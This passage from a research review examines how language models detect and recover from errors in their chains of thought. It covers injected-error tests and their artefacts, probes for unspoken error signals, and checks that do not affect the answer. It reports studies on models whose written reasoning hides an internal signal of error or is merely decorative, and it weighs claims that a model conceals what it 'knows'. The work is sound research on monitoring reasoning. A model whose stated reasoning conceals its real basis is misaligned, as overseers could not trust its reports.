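The amount of wrong text probably also explains much of the conflict between the two main studies of reasoning models. Von Recum and colleagues left the model's own correct reasoning in place before most of their changes, while in the other study the unhelpful thoughts made up the whole chain so far. The results for "Wait" fit this explanation, since it helped most when an unrelated opening came early. This suggests that models were most easily misled when they had little reasoning of their own to return to.

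The scoring makes a smaller difference. Under von Recum and colleagues' five-out-of-eight rule, a model with an 80% chance of success on each continuation would pass 94% of problems. But in the test with repeated wrong steps, which used plain accuracy, all but the smallest model still scored above 94% after one wrong step.

The position of an error also matters, since more steps can build on an early one. Jia and Mu found that errors propagated in Gemma 2 9B in 20% of cases when one or two steps remained and in 41% when nine or more remained, although harder problems also tend to have longer chains. Von Recum and colleagues also found that early changes harmed reasoning models more than later ones. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal always altered the last step of the partial solution, so they could not measure the effect of position.

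### What outsiders can test on closed models

Tsui worked mostly with open-weight models because few closed ones allow prefilling, in which the user supplies the start of the model's reply. The researchers who injected unhelpful thoughts could not include OpenAI's o1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the same reason. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), the newer models Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 do not allow prefilling either.

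Researchers who cannot edit a closed model's reasoning can put the error in the prompt, as Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal did with GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, or in an earlier turn of the conversation, as Chen and colleagues did with GPT-4o. Neither method plants an error in the model's private reasoning. High scores on tests that put the error in the prompt are particularly weak evidence of self-correction, because Tsui found that models handle errors in a user's message much better than errors in their own turn. None of these studies tested recovery from planted errors in a closed model newer than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and the largest models whose reasoning von Recum and colleagues altered had 32 billion parameters.

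Researchers can study how models recover from their own errors without the access needed to plant errors in their reasoning. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary ones on visual puzzles and similar tasks. On tasks where step-by-step work helped, the reasoning models reached the right answer after a detected failure two to three times as often as the ordinary ones. On mixed tasks, both recovered at similar rates.

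*When to Intervene?* (2026) studied AI agents carrying out multi-step computer tasks. The agents recovered without help from 659 of 1,202 errors (54.8%) in general computer tasks and from 66 of 201 (32.8%) in web tasks. On the tasks both models attempted, Claude Sonnet 4.5's recovery rate was 20.6 percentage points higher than Claude 3.7's. Unlike a model reasoning only in text, however, an agent can see the result of each action on the screen, and a failed click is a clue that something went wrong.

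## What distorts injected-error tests

The result of an injected-error test depends partly on factors other than the model's reasoning, such as whether the chain already states its answer, whether the model needs the chain to reach an answer, and whether the planted error resembles the model's own errors.

### The line that states the answer

Solutions in GSM8K and similar benchmarks usually end with a sentence such as "The answer is 24". A model that reads the whole solution before answering can copy that number, whatever the earlier steps contain.

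To measure how much this matters, Garcia gave Qwen 2.5-3B complete GSM8K solutions and corrupted every step in the first, middle or last third. The corruption raised numbers by one and swapped operations such as plus and minus, so in the last third it could also change the stated answer. Garcia then repeated the test with the answer line removed.

| Solution given to Qwen 2.5-3B | Accuracy with the answer line | Accuracy without it |
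|---|---|---|
| Intact | 97% | 96% |
| First third corrupted | 98% | 94% |
| Middle third corrupted | 97% | 90% |
| Last third corrupted | 21% | 92% |

With the answer line in place, corrupting the last third of the chain lowered accuracy by 76 percentage points, while corrupting the first or middle third did no harm. A researcher who ran only this version would conclude that the model relies on the last few steps. Without the answer line, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by 4 points, and the middle third became the most sensitive. Garcia gives the sample size for the 76-point drop as 100 in one place and 300 in another, but a drop that large would be clear with either.

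The last calculation may still matter more than the 4 points suggest. The solutions could be as short as four steps, so the last third often held only a sentence or two, and removing the answer line left little there to corrupt. A second experiment avoids this problem by varying the reasoning and the final line separately:

| Reasoning | Final line | Qwen 2.5-3B accuracy | Qwen3-8B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
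| Correct | Correct | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong | Correct | 95% | 99% |
| Correct | Wrong | 40% | 35% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% | 5% |

A correct final line almost completely made up for wrong reasoning. Garcia puts the effect of the reasoning at only 1 to 5 percentage points, but that figure holds only when the final line is correct. When the final line is wrong, correct reasoning adds 38 points for the smaller model and 31 for the larger one.

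Whether a model follows an injected line depends on the line's position as well as its content. Qwen 2.5-7B followed a wrong answer 59% of the time when the answer appeared at the end of the chain, but 2% of the time when it appeared in a header above the question.

Garcia tested ten models on chains of thought with correct reasoning and a wrong final line. The last column shows how often each model could answer without a chain.

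| Model | Followed the wrong line | Correct from the question alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 63% | 6% |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 47% | 8% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 100% | 5% |
| Mistral 7B | 98% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 98% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 73% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 48% | 8% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 30% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 6% | 27% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 1% | 30% |

The tendency to follow the wrong final line is strongest at around 7 billion parameters and has almost disappeared at 32 billion. The 100% for Qwen 2.5-7B includes answers with a stray minus sign in front, which the model often added and Garcia ignored when scoring. Counting only exact matches gives 30%. The 59% comes from a different version of the test, which Garcia also used for the two larger Qwen 2.5 models, so the fairest comparison within that family is 59%, 6% and 1%. The trend suggests that much larger models would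 mostly ignore a wrong final line, but Garcia tested none above 32 billion parameters, so these results can't confirm it.

### Reading a chain and continuing one

The answer line distorts results most in tests where the model reads a completed chain, because it can reveal the answer in advance. If the experimenter deletes everything after the error and makes the model continue, the original answer line is deleted too. The model then has to write its own, which is a result of the test.

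Another of Garcia's experiments shows how different the two situations are. Qwen 2.5-3B wrote solutions to 200 problems, and Garcia stopped it after each step and asked for the answer. It was right 2% of the time after one step, 14% after two and 27% after three, compared with 56% when it finished. Writing the steps evidently helped the model reach the right answer. Yet when Garcia took correct solutions that the same model had written and attached a wrong final line, the model followed that line 69% of the time.

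Garcia presents the 76-point drop as a replication of Lanham and colleagues' protocol and argues that published conclusions may rest on the same artefact. This criticism applies to later studies that edit part of a chain and leave the rest unchanged, but not to the original experiment. There, the model rewrote everything after the mistake, so no answer line from the old chain remained.

Making the model continue doesn't help if the planted text states an answer. For trivial questions, Tsui plants "The answer is 3", and one of Jia and Mu's verbal errors is a confident statement of a wrong answer. A model that accepts such a sentence may be copying a conclusion, which is a different failure from building on a faulty step.

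The obvious remedy is to remove the answer line, but the text that replaces it can also distort results. When Garcia substituted "Therefore. Let me verify this computation.", Qwen 2.5-7B put a minus sign in front of 94 of 100 answers. A blander sentence prevented most of these sign errors, but accuracy on intact chains still fell from 61% to 27%. Garcia therefore compared the two formats on the 76 problems that the model solved in both. On these problems, corrupting the last third of the chain lowered accuracy by 97 points with the answer line and 11 without it. Anyone who removes the line needs to measure accuracy on intact chains again before inserting errors.

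Judge models have a similar weakness. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, examined a metric that counts a solution as a success only if its answer is right and a judge approves the chain. They took 720 correct solutions to maths problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese and changed one number in the middle of each, leaving the answer alone. Three judges accepted 93%, 98% and 90% of the intact solutions, and 93%, 98% and 92% of the altered ones.

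Two of the judges became much stricter only when the final answer was wrong, and they became less strict again if the chain had the same wrong answer throughout. The third accepted most of the wrong answers as well. The steps after the altered number used the right values, as in a silent recovery, so a lenient reader might take the number for a typing error. But a metric meant to check reasoning should not miss it so consistently. Compared with checking only the answers, requiring the judge's approval lowered scores by an average of 19.7 points for an older generation of models and by 4.1 points for a newer one.

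### Questions the model can answer without the chain

A planted error can't do much harm if the model already knows the answer. Suppose two studies each report that corrupting the chain lowers accuracy from 90% to 85%:

| | Study A | Study B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the intact chain | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy with the corrupted chain | 85% | 85% |
| Accuracy from the question alone | 84% | 10% |
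| Points the intact chain adds | 6 | 80 |
| Points lost to corruption | 5 | 5 |

Corruption caused a five-point loss in both studies. That was nearly all of the 6 points the chain added in study A, but only a small fraction of the 80 points it added in study B. Only the third row shows this difference.

That row is the question-only control. When the chain of thought adds as little as it does in study A, the model may hardly have used it. This is probably one reason planted errors do the least harm on easy tasks.

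Garcia recommends three checks for any study that corrupts chains:

1. Run the question-only control and confirm that the chain raises accuracy by a statistically significant amount.
2. Record where the chains state their final answer.
3. Corrupt the first, middle and last parts separately, and report all three results.

If the chains end in an answer line, Garcia also advises running the third check again with the line removed.

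A set of 60 synthetic problems shows why the checks should be used together. Their chains name the important quantities at the start and do not restate the answer at the end. Phi-3-mini solved 80% of the problems with the chain and 23% without it, so the model passes the first check. Corrupting the first third of the chain cut accuracy to 3%, while corrupting the last third left it at 70%. On GSM8K, the same model was most sensitive to corruption in the last third. A study that used only one of these formats, or corrupted only one position, would have produced a misleading rule about which steps matter.

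Qwen 2.5-3B solved 18% of the synthetic problems with the chain of thought and 8% without it. With only 60 problems, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance, so Qwen's results on this set are hard to interpret. Garcia calls this case borderline and relies mainly on Phi-3-mini.

The control also rules out the explanation that larger models resist a wrong final line because they already know the answer. Qwen 2.5-32B answered 30 of 100 questions correctly with no chain, but it followed the wrong line on only one of the other 70.

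Garcia's control has the model answer immediately, which is a fair comparison when the model being tested only has to read a chain and answer. A model that continues from the error can abandon the planted text and start again, so the control for a continuation test should probably let the model write too. Qwen 2.5-3B got 6% of GSM8K questions right when it answered immediately, but about half when it could write its own solution.

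By that standard, some high recovery rates are less informative than they seem. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that every model had already solved, so none of the models needed the altered chain to reach the answer. Their results show that a wrong step seldom misled the models, but not whether the models repaired the step or solved the problem afresh.

### Planted errors and a model's own errors

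Most injected-error tests assume that a model treats a planted error much like one of its own. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, by Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), gives good reason to doubt this.

The researchers wanted to teach self-correction without reinforcement learning. They trained three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 sudoku. A fifth of the training chains contained one to four planted errors, each followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. The models were not trained to predict the errors themselves, so that they would learn to repair mistakes without learning to make them. A second version of each model was trained only on correct chains.

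To test the result, Wu and colleagues cut chains just after the first error and had the trained model continue. Some of the errors were newly planted. The others were real errors, but they came from the version trained only on correct chains, so they were not strictly the tested model's own.

The trained models usually recognised planted errors but far fewer real ones. In sudoku, Qwen recognised 94% of planted errors and 8% of real ones. In multiplication, Gemma recognised 83% and 20%. Qwen did best in multiplication, where it recognised 100% of planted errors and 78% of real ones, but its rate of successful correction still fell from 99% to 40%. The training raised accuracy by less than 5 percentage points in multiplication. In sudoku, it raised accuracy by about 10 points for two of the models and not at all for the third.

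Poor imitation of real errors doesn't explain the gap in multiplication. Wu and colleagues studied the models' mistakes before writing the program that planted errors, and with 10,000 attempts at each step, it reproduced between 95% and 99% of the real errors exactly. They report no such check for sudoku, where Qwen's recognition rate fell sharply. The models also missed most of their real errors in sudoku, even though checking a move only requires looking at its row, column and box, so the problem isn't simply that checking a step is as hard as working it out.

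A better explanation may be that a planted error is usually a step the model would not have written, so it stands out. A real error is a step the model was likely to write. Wu and colleagues suggest that it is still the most likely step when the model tries again, which would explain why models sometimes wrote "Ah! I made a mistake" and then made the same mistake.

It is safer to say that models often repeated errors they recognised but didn't correct. Wu and colleagues write that they almost always did, but their figures for Qwen in multiplication don't fit that. Of every 100 real errors, Qwen recognised 78 and corrected 40, which leaves 38 that it recognised but didn't correct. It repeated the original error in a quarter of its 60 failures, or 15 cases. Even if it had recognised the error in all 15, that would be only about two-fifths of the 38.

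The experiment used very small models on two narrow tasks, and it tested a training method rather than a measure. It still matters for measurement because a model scored only on planted errors would have looked excellent at self-correction. Mukherjee and colleagues found that judges also do better on planted errors than on natural ones.

### The case for planting errors anyway

Tsui argues that planted errors are essential for separating a lack of knowledge from a failure to use it. Putting the same error in the user's message and in the model's own turn separates these two causes, which are mixed together in errors the model makes itself.

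Both positions can be right, because they concern different questions. Suppose a model makes 100 errors in ordinary use, 90 on problems it can't solve and 10 from slips on problems it can. Even if it checked its work perfectly, it could repair only about 10 of them. If 100 errors were planted in problems it can solve, the same model might repair 80. The 80% measures how often the model corrects errors it is able to correct, while the 10% is closer to what a user would see. Using the first figure to estimate the second would overstate how often the model corrects its errors in ordinary use.

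Collections of a model's own errors have the opposite bias. Tsui's set leaves out any error that a model caught while writing. The remaining errors are the hardest to catch, and the models caught only roughly 4% to 11% of them when they appeared in a user's message. Leaving out the two hardest groups of maths problems raised the share for three models from 6–10% to 10–13%. This would be expected if lack of knowledge explains many of the failures, but the samples are too small to be sure.

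Part of Tsui's set comes from *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the best-known collection of natural errors. It contains 3,400 solutions that twelve open-weight models wrote for maths problems ranging from school level to olympiads. Experts marked the first wrong step in each solution, or marked the whole solution correct. They looked for invalid deductions, misunderstood concepts and missing conditions as well as wrong calculations. Planted errors usually cover a narrower range, and often consist of one changed number.

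Many of the natural errors did not prevent a right answer. Among solutions with the right final answer, 3.5% contained a wrong step on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. The last two are collections of olympiad-level problems.

These percentages are calculated from chains with right answers, so they aren't recovery rates, which measure how many chains with errors reach the right answer. Zheng and colleagues also chose equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so the collection doesn't reflect how often the models fail. And a wrong step before a right answer need not involve any recovery. A missing justification, for example, is a real fault in a proof but may not affect the answer. Experimenters such as Yee and colleagues choose errors that would lead to a wrong answer if the model followed them. An uncorrected planted error is therefore probably more harmful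 to the answer than the average uncorrected natural error, though planted errors may be easier to notice.

Natural errors are also harder to label than planted ones, whose location the experimenter already knows. Zheng and colleagues used annotators who had doctoral-level mathematical expertise and could consult reference solutions, but still discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because too few annotators agreed. Even among the Omni-MATH solutions with errors that they kept, the first three annotators agreed only 48% of the time.

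ProcessBench tests whether a judge can find an error, not whether the model that made the error can correct it. Researchers still use it to test error detection, as in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026). To test self-correction, they would have to cut off each solution after the step marked as wrong and return it to the model that wrote it.

A method from Macar and colleagues might combine the advantages of both kinds of error. To insert a sentence with a particular meaning into a chain, they sampled many possible next sentences from the model and kept one that expressed it. An experimenter could produce errors the same way, by taking a problem the model usually solves, sampling the next step many times and keeping a wrong one. The error would be the model's own, and the model's usual success on the problem would show that it has the knowledge to correct the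 error.

Using a model's own mistakes on problems it can solve would still leave out errors that come from ignorance, and a strong model might need a great many samples before it made a mistake on such a problem. Whether the inserted text is handwritten or model-generated could also matter in unexpected ways. In the blackmail scenario, about a quarter of the handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the surrounding text, compared with 11% of the model's own sentences. In mathematics, the model ignored its own sentences more often than handwritten ones, much as the models trained by Wu and colleagues ignored real errors.

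## Unspoken error signals and written checks that change nothing

A chain of thought may sound confident and leave out signs of an error that are present in the model's activations. It may also include a careful-looking check that has no effect on the answer. Both faults can mislead readers, and a search for contradictions would usually miss them because neither requires two conflicting statements in the text.

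### Training a probe to spot wrong answers

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked for unspoken signs of error in Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba. It solved 100 competition maths problems in numbered steps, and they labelled each chain 1 if the final answer was wrong and 0 if it was right. They then recorded the activations at the last token of each chain and fitted a simple formula to them:

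p(wrong) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, about two thousand numbers for this model. The probe multiplies each number by its weight in the list w, then adds up the products and a constant b. The function σ turns the total into a probability. Training adjusts the weights until these probabilities match the labels as closely as possible, and it leaves the language model unchanged. Yuan and colleagues trained one probe per candidate layer and kept the best.

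On 200 new problems, the probe distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.95. The model's own confidence ratings did so much less well, with an AUROC of 0.67. On a scale from 1 to 5, they averaged 4.55 for wrong answers and 4.87 for right ones. In one problem, 52 cows each give 5 litres of milk a day, and the question is how much the farmer collects in a week. The model multiplied the daily 260 litres by 30 instead of 7 and rated its confidence 5 out of 5, while the probe estimated a 0.93 probability of error.

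A probe could also predict the outcome from the end of the first step, with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier that counted the words in that step. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model "knows" from the start whether its reasoning will succeed and conceals this from the reader.

That comparison is weaker than it looks. The 0.79 comes from only 89 problems, on which a probe given the whole chain scored just 0.80. The word classifier was also given only the text of the first step, while the activations reflect the question as well, so the probe would have had an advantage even if it detected only the question's difficulty.

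Counting words is also a weak test of what the text reveals. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) applied a stronger text classifier to finished chains from two Qwen3 reasoning models. It used eleven features, such as the number of sentences and how often the model backtracked, and scored 0.77 and 0.78, against 0.81 for a probe. They had decided in advance that only a lead of 0.05 would count as evidence that a probe was using information in the activations, and the probe's lead was smaller.

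### Reading the error or reading the difficulty

Suppose a model always solves 100 easy problems and always fails 100 hard ones. A probe that detects only how hard the question is would get a perfect AUROC on these 200 chains without detecting anything about the reasoning in them.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, puts this into a formula. An AUROC compares pairs of chains, one right and one wrong, and the two may answer the same problem or different ones:

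overall AUROC = λ × AUROC within problems + (1 − λ) × AUROC between problems

λ is the share of pairs in which both chains answer the same problem. A probe that reads only difficulty scores exactly 0.5 within problems. Yuan and colleagues' main test had one chain per problem, so λ was zero and every comparison was between different problems. The 0.95 therefore cannot show, by itself, that the probe detected anything about the particular attempt.

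Problem difficulty alone can produce numbers this high. Bulut predicted whether each of 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 chains was right using only the results of other attempts at the same problem, and got an AUROC of 0.87. Bulut then rebuilt another study's early-warning probe, which reads the activations after only four tokens. It scored 0.85 across problems but 0.50, which is chance, within the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong answers to compare. A further check found a signal within three of those problems. In two of the three, the failed chains were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, apparently because the model had answered without reasoning.

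Yuan and colleagues ran a within-problem check, but only for the probe that reads the whole chain. They sampled five chains for each of 50 problems and compared the probe's scores for right and wrong answers to the same problem. They report the difference as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations. They give d as 0.55 to 0.83 in the text, but the values in their table range from 0.13 to 0.69. The reasoning model, which they report separately, had a negative d, meaning that its right answers got worse scores on average than its wrong ones.

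| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, cross-validated on the 100 training problems | AUROC, new problems | Within-problem d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% | 0.918 | 0.724 | – |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53% | 0.953 | 0.956 | 0.55 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 39% | 0.936 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 0.669 | 0.737 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46% | 0.703 | 0.811 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65% | 0.762 | – | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 53% | 0.956 | – | – |
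| Qwen2.5-72B | 33% | 0.977 | – | – |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 76% | 0.884 | 0.852 | −0.30 |

If the scores for right and wrong chains followed bell curves of equal width, a d of 0.55 would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.65, and a d of 0.13 to about 0.54. So the 3B model probably carries some information about the individual attempt, but much less than one would infer from the 0.95 figure. The samples are small, with 13 to 24 usable problems per model.

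Qwen2.5-72B, the largest model, solved fewer problems than the 1.5B version, so many of its chains probably failed for some reason other than bad mathematics. Yuan and colleagues capped chains at 512 tokens. If the 72B model often reached that limit before finishing, a probe at the last token could score very well by detecting unfinished text.

Even a good prediction that the answer is wrong may not reveal where the reasoning failed. Subhnil and colleagues restarted each failed chain from many points to find the step after which the model almost never recovered. The larger model's probe rated 81% of the chains with such a step as more likely right than wrong. No individual probe located the step better than always guessing the same fraction of the way through the chain. Subhnil and colleagues caution that their step labels are noisy, so a better probe might still succeed.

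### Four attempts to use the signal

If a model did register its errors, someone might be able to use that signal to fix them. Yuan and colleagues tried four ways on the 3B and 7B Qwen models:

- **Steering.** They subtracted the probe's error direction from the activations while the model wrote. Accuracy rose by at most 4 percentage points, and the strongest setting cost the 3B model 6 points.
- **Selection.** They sampled up to twelve chains per problem and kept the one with the lowest error score. With twelve chains, this gave the 3B model 62% accuracy, against 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote.
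- **Revision.** They asked the model to review its solution. Doing this every time lowered accuracy by 3 points, and doing it only for answers known to be wrong raised it by 1 point.
- **Patching.** They blended in activations from a correct chain for the same problem. An equal blend cut the 3B model's accuracy from 65% to zero.

They conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal", meaning that it can indicate an error but cannot correct it. The selection result suggests a simpler explanation, that the probe reads the difficulty of the question rather than the correctness of the chain. All twelve chains answer the same question, so difficulty can't distinguish them. For 88% of the problems, at least one of the twelve chains was right, and a probe that could separate right chains from wrong ones at 0.95 would have picked a right one much more often.

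The patching result is hard to interpret, because an edit that wrecks the model's output shows only that the edit was too crude. One variant, subtracting the error direction, seemed to help, raising the 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47% on problems with mixed outcomes. But those percentages fit a sample of 15 chains, in which case the gain would be only two more right answers. Jia and Mu had similarly little success steering with their probes.

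### Wrong numbers in the context

*The Knowing-Saying Gap* controls for difficulty by using two versions of each problem, in which the model works through a calculation over several turns. In one version, the experimenters silently replace an earlier result with a wrong one, which might be off by one, ten times too large or in the wrong unit. The question is the same in both versions, so its difficulty cannot reveal which one contains the error.

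The probes in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* detected errors almost perfectly in all five models. Their AUROC stayed above 0.91 even for kinds of error absent from their training data. But the four models running without extended reasoning each gave 258 responses and never hedged.

Some of this signal may be superficial. A probe on the average of the embeddings, the numbers that represent each token before the model relates it to its context, reached about 0.91, so the digits and units in the corrupted text carried much of the signal. The probe at the final token is better evidence that the model had computed something, because it was at chance on the embeddings and improved sharply after one layer.

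The probes performed near chance at predicting whether the error would spoil the final answer, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.53. This is consistent with the models representing the wrong number in the same way whether or not they go on to use it, but the probes had few cases to learn from. The 258 responses seem to come from 86 problems in three versions each, and the models solved only 23% to 31% of the clean versions, so at most about 27 problems per model could have gone from right to wrong.

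In a further test, the model rewrote the corrupted step whenever the probe flagged an error. The share of corrupted chains that were flagged fell from nearly all to about a third, but the answers did not improve. The wrong number was evidently not the main cause of the wrong answers, which is unsurprising because the models also failed most of the clean problems.

These probes detect a number that someone other than the model put in the context, which is far from showing that a model detects its own mistake without reporting it.

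### Inserting doubt after the model's own errors

Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, studied models' own errors on problems they solved in some attempts and failed in others. After every step, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Phi-4 wrote percentages for their confidence in that step and in the chain so far. A judge model then found the first error in each of 2,017 flawed chains.

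The confidence percentages hardly changed when the models made errors. Average confidence in the wrong step ranged from 95.3% for Qwen to 99.9% for Phi-4. Confidence in the chain up to that point fell by ten points or more at 8.7% of Llama's errors and at no more than 1.6% of the other models' errors. Among steps at the same position in a chain, this confidence separated sound steps from unsound ones with an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.56.

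Theron then cut the chains just after the wrong step, replaced both percentages with either 95% or 10%, and had the models continue. Some of the prompts also told the model to re-examine its work if its confidence in the chain fell below 50%. As a control, Theron did the same after correct steps. These are the shares of right answers with the extra instruction:

| Model | After a wrong step, marked 95% | After a wrong step, marked 10% | After a correct step, marked 95% | After a correct step, marked 10% |
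|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.0% | 38.0% | 89.8% | 84.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.6% | 32.5% | 76.2% | 53.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 6.9% | 9.4% | 69.3% | 58.3% |
| Phi-4 | 3.5% | 38.5% | 90.3% | 81.2% |

A low number that the models had not chosen made them more likely to repair real errors, even without the extra instruction, but it also led them to abandon sound reasoning. The drop for Phi-4 could be due to chance, but the drops for the other three models are statistically significant.

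Anyone who uses a monitor to insert doubt therefore needs to know how often its alarms are right. Theron calculates the break-even point as the loss on correct steps divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. For Llama, that is 22.8/(15.9 + 22.8), or 59%, so a monitor whose alarms were right half the time would do more harm than good. For Qwen, the break-even point is about 28%.

Models often fail to correct errors as well as to detect them. Even when a sentence said which step was wrong, success rates ranged from 13% for Mistral to 43% for Phi-4, on problems that each model could sometimes solve.

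### The True Thinking Score

A written check is easier to test than an unspoken signal, because an experimenter can alter it and see whether the answer moves. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, turned this into a score for every step, the True Thinking Score (TTS):

TTS = ½ × (|P(a | C, s) − P(a | C, s′)| + |P(a | C′, s) − P(a | C′, s′)|)

Here a is the answer the model gives after its full chain, s is the step, and C is everything before it. In s′ and C′, the experimenters have shifted the numbers by one, two or three, or deleted the step if it has no numbers. P is the probability the model gives to a when it has to answer immediately after the step.

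The first difference measures whether the model needs the step when the earlier work is intact. The second measures whether the step can lead the model to the answer when the earlier work is faulty. Zhao and colleagues include both because a step that is unnecessary in an intact chain may still be able to correct a faulty one.

Suppose the pens chain ends with "Check: 4 × 3 + 5 = 17". The model's confidence in 17 is 0.98 with this check and 0.97 when the check's numbers are altered. When the earlier steps contain errors, its confidence in 17 is 0.20 with the correct check and 0.19 with the altered one. The score averages the two differences, ½ × (0.01 + 0.01) = 0.01, so the check barely changes the model's confidence. If the correct check had raised confidence to 0.80 despite the earlier errors, the score would have been ½ × (0.01 + 0.61) = 0.31.

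Zhao and colleagues call steps with very low scores decorative. On the MATH benchmark, nearly 60% of the steps from Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, as did about 35% of those from Kimi K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters. Few steps had a large effect. On AIME competition problems, only 6.4% of the steps from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored above 0.3.

These shares probably exaggerate how many steps in a chain have no effect on the answer. The model has to answer immediately after the step, before it can write anything that builds on that step. In a long problem, an early step such as "let x be the length of the side" cannot make the final number much more likely at that point, even if every later line depends on x. Zhao and colleagues found that later steps scored higher on average, which fits this explanation, and they acknowledge that the score may miss some of the ways a step matters.

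When they also deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps and gave the model the shortened chain, it kept most of its accuracy. This shows that the model did not need to reread those steps once the later results were on the page, but it may still have needed to write them to produce those results.

### Checks the model ignores

The objection about early steps matters much less for checks, which usually come after the main calculation. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, the model finds that the side of an octagon is 4.14 inches. It then writes "Wait, but let me compute", recalculates the value to seven decimal places and gets 4.14 again. Every step of this check scored below 0.005. In another example, a check of a trigonometric simplification changed the model's confidence by less than a hundred-billionth.

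When a model is already certain of a right answer, a check that confirms it can hardly change the answer. A check would be useful for catching a mistake, so the half of the score measured with damaged earlier steps is more informative. Zhao and colleagues found cases where the model wrote a correct check after planted errors but still gave the wrong answer. They also sorted the low-scoring steps by type. Some were checks, but most were ordinary calculations. We can't work out from this breakdown what share of all checks have no effect on the answer.

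They then tried to make models use the ignored checks. They calculated the average difference in activations between high-scoring and low-scoring steps, and added this direction to the activations of the check. Doing this at the best layer recovered about 51% of the answers. In a related test on competition problems, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B followed altered steps it had previously ignored in 55% of cases when the same direction was added, compared with 4% for a random direction. Changing activations therefore seems to control whether a model uses a step more easily than whether its reasoning is right.

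In *Decorative Chain-of-Thought*, Saffarini tested eleven closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5, for reasoning that does not affect the answer. Saffarini altered the model's own chain by adding an arithmetic error or a false fact, reversing an inference, or removing a step. Saffarini calls a chain decorative if the answer stays the same even though the model can follow the corrupted reasoning when asked to. The second condition helps rule out the possibility that the model misread the change. About a fifth of the 1,320 trials met this definition.

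When Saffarini asked models whether a corrupted chain contained an error, they reported the error in only 4.1% of trials with a hint and 1.5% without a hint. Apparent detection rose above 95% when the chains followed a rigid "Step 1, Step 2" template, and Saffarini attributes this to simple text matching. Mittal and Arike's judges detected around 90% of the faults in whole chains. Because detection rates vary so much between set-ups, a model's failure to report an error when asked is poor evidence about whether it used the faulty step.

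### What a count of "wait" measures

The simplest measure of self-correction is a count of phrases such as "wait" and "let me check". The octagon check would add one to that count, just as a real repair would.

Theron's data show how easily the count comes apart from repair. A program searched the continuations for words such as "wait", "mistake" and "recalculate", and a manual review of 100 matches found that 94% involved real reconsideration. With the confidence marked at 10% and the instruction to re-examine, the models used these words almost as often after correct steps as after wrong ones:

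| Model | Backtracking words after a wrong step | Backtracking words after a correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.7% | 42.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.3% | 91.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 29.5% | 23.7% |
| Phi-4 | 83.5% | 83.5% |

Without the inserted doubt, the words were a better sign of an error. When the confidence read 95%, Llama used them after 49% of wrong steps and at most 4.5% of correct ones. But they were a poor sign that the model had corrected the error. Only 17% of its continuations from wrong steps reached the right answer, so at least about two-thirds of those containing such words still failed.

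A model can also correct an error while using few backtracking words. When a sentence told Qwen which step was wrong, without the instruction to re-examine, it reached the right answer 37% of the time and used backtracking words in only 7% of its continuations. With the 10% mark and the instruction, its success rate was nearly the same, but it used backtracking words almost seven times as often, so a count of those words would rank the second condition far ahead.

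Any training or prompt that encourages these phrases is therefore likely to make them less informative. Reasoning models are an example, since reinforcement learning increased their use of "wait". *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) cites evidence that the word tends to appear where the model is unsure what to write next and correlates only weakly with better performance.

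Researchers have proposed several ways to identify useful reconsideration. *Oops, Wait* (2026) tracks the probability of the answer through the chain to find where it jumps. A "wait" before the jump usually extends or revises the reasoning, while one after it mostly rechecks a settled answer. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) counts an "aha" moment only if the model changes its strategy and the change improves performance. *AhaPro* (2026) also examines whether the model keeps an improvement, because a chain can reach a better intermediate result and then lose it before the final answer.

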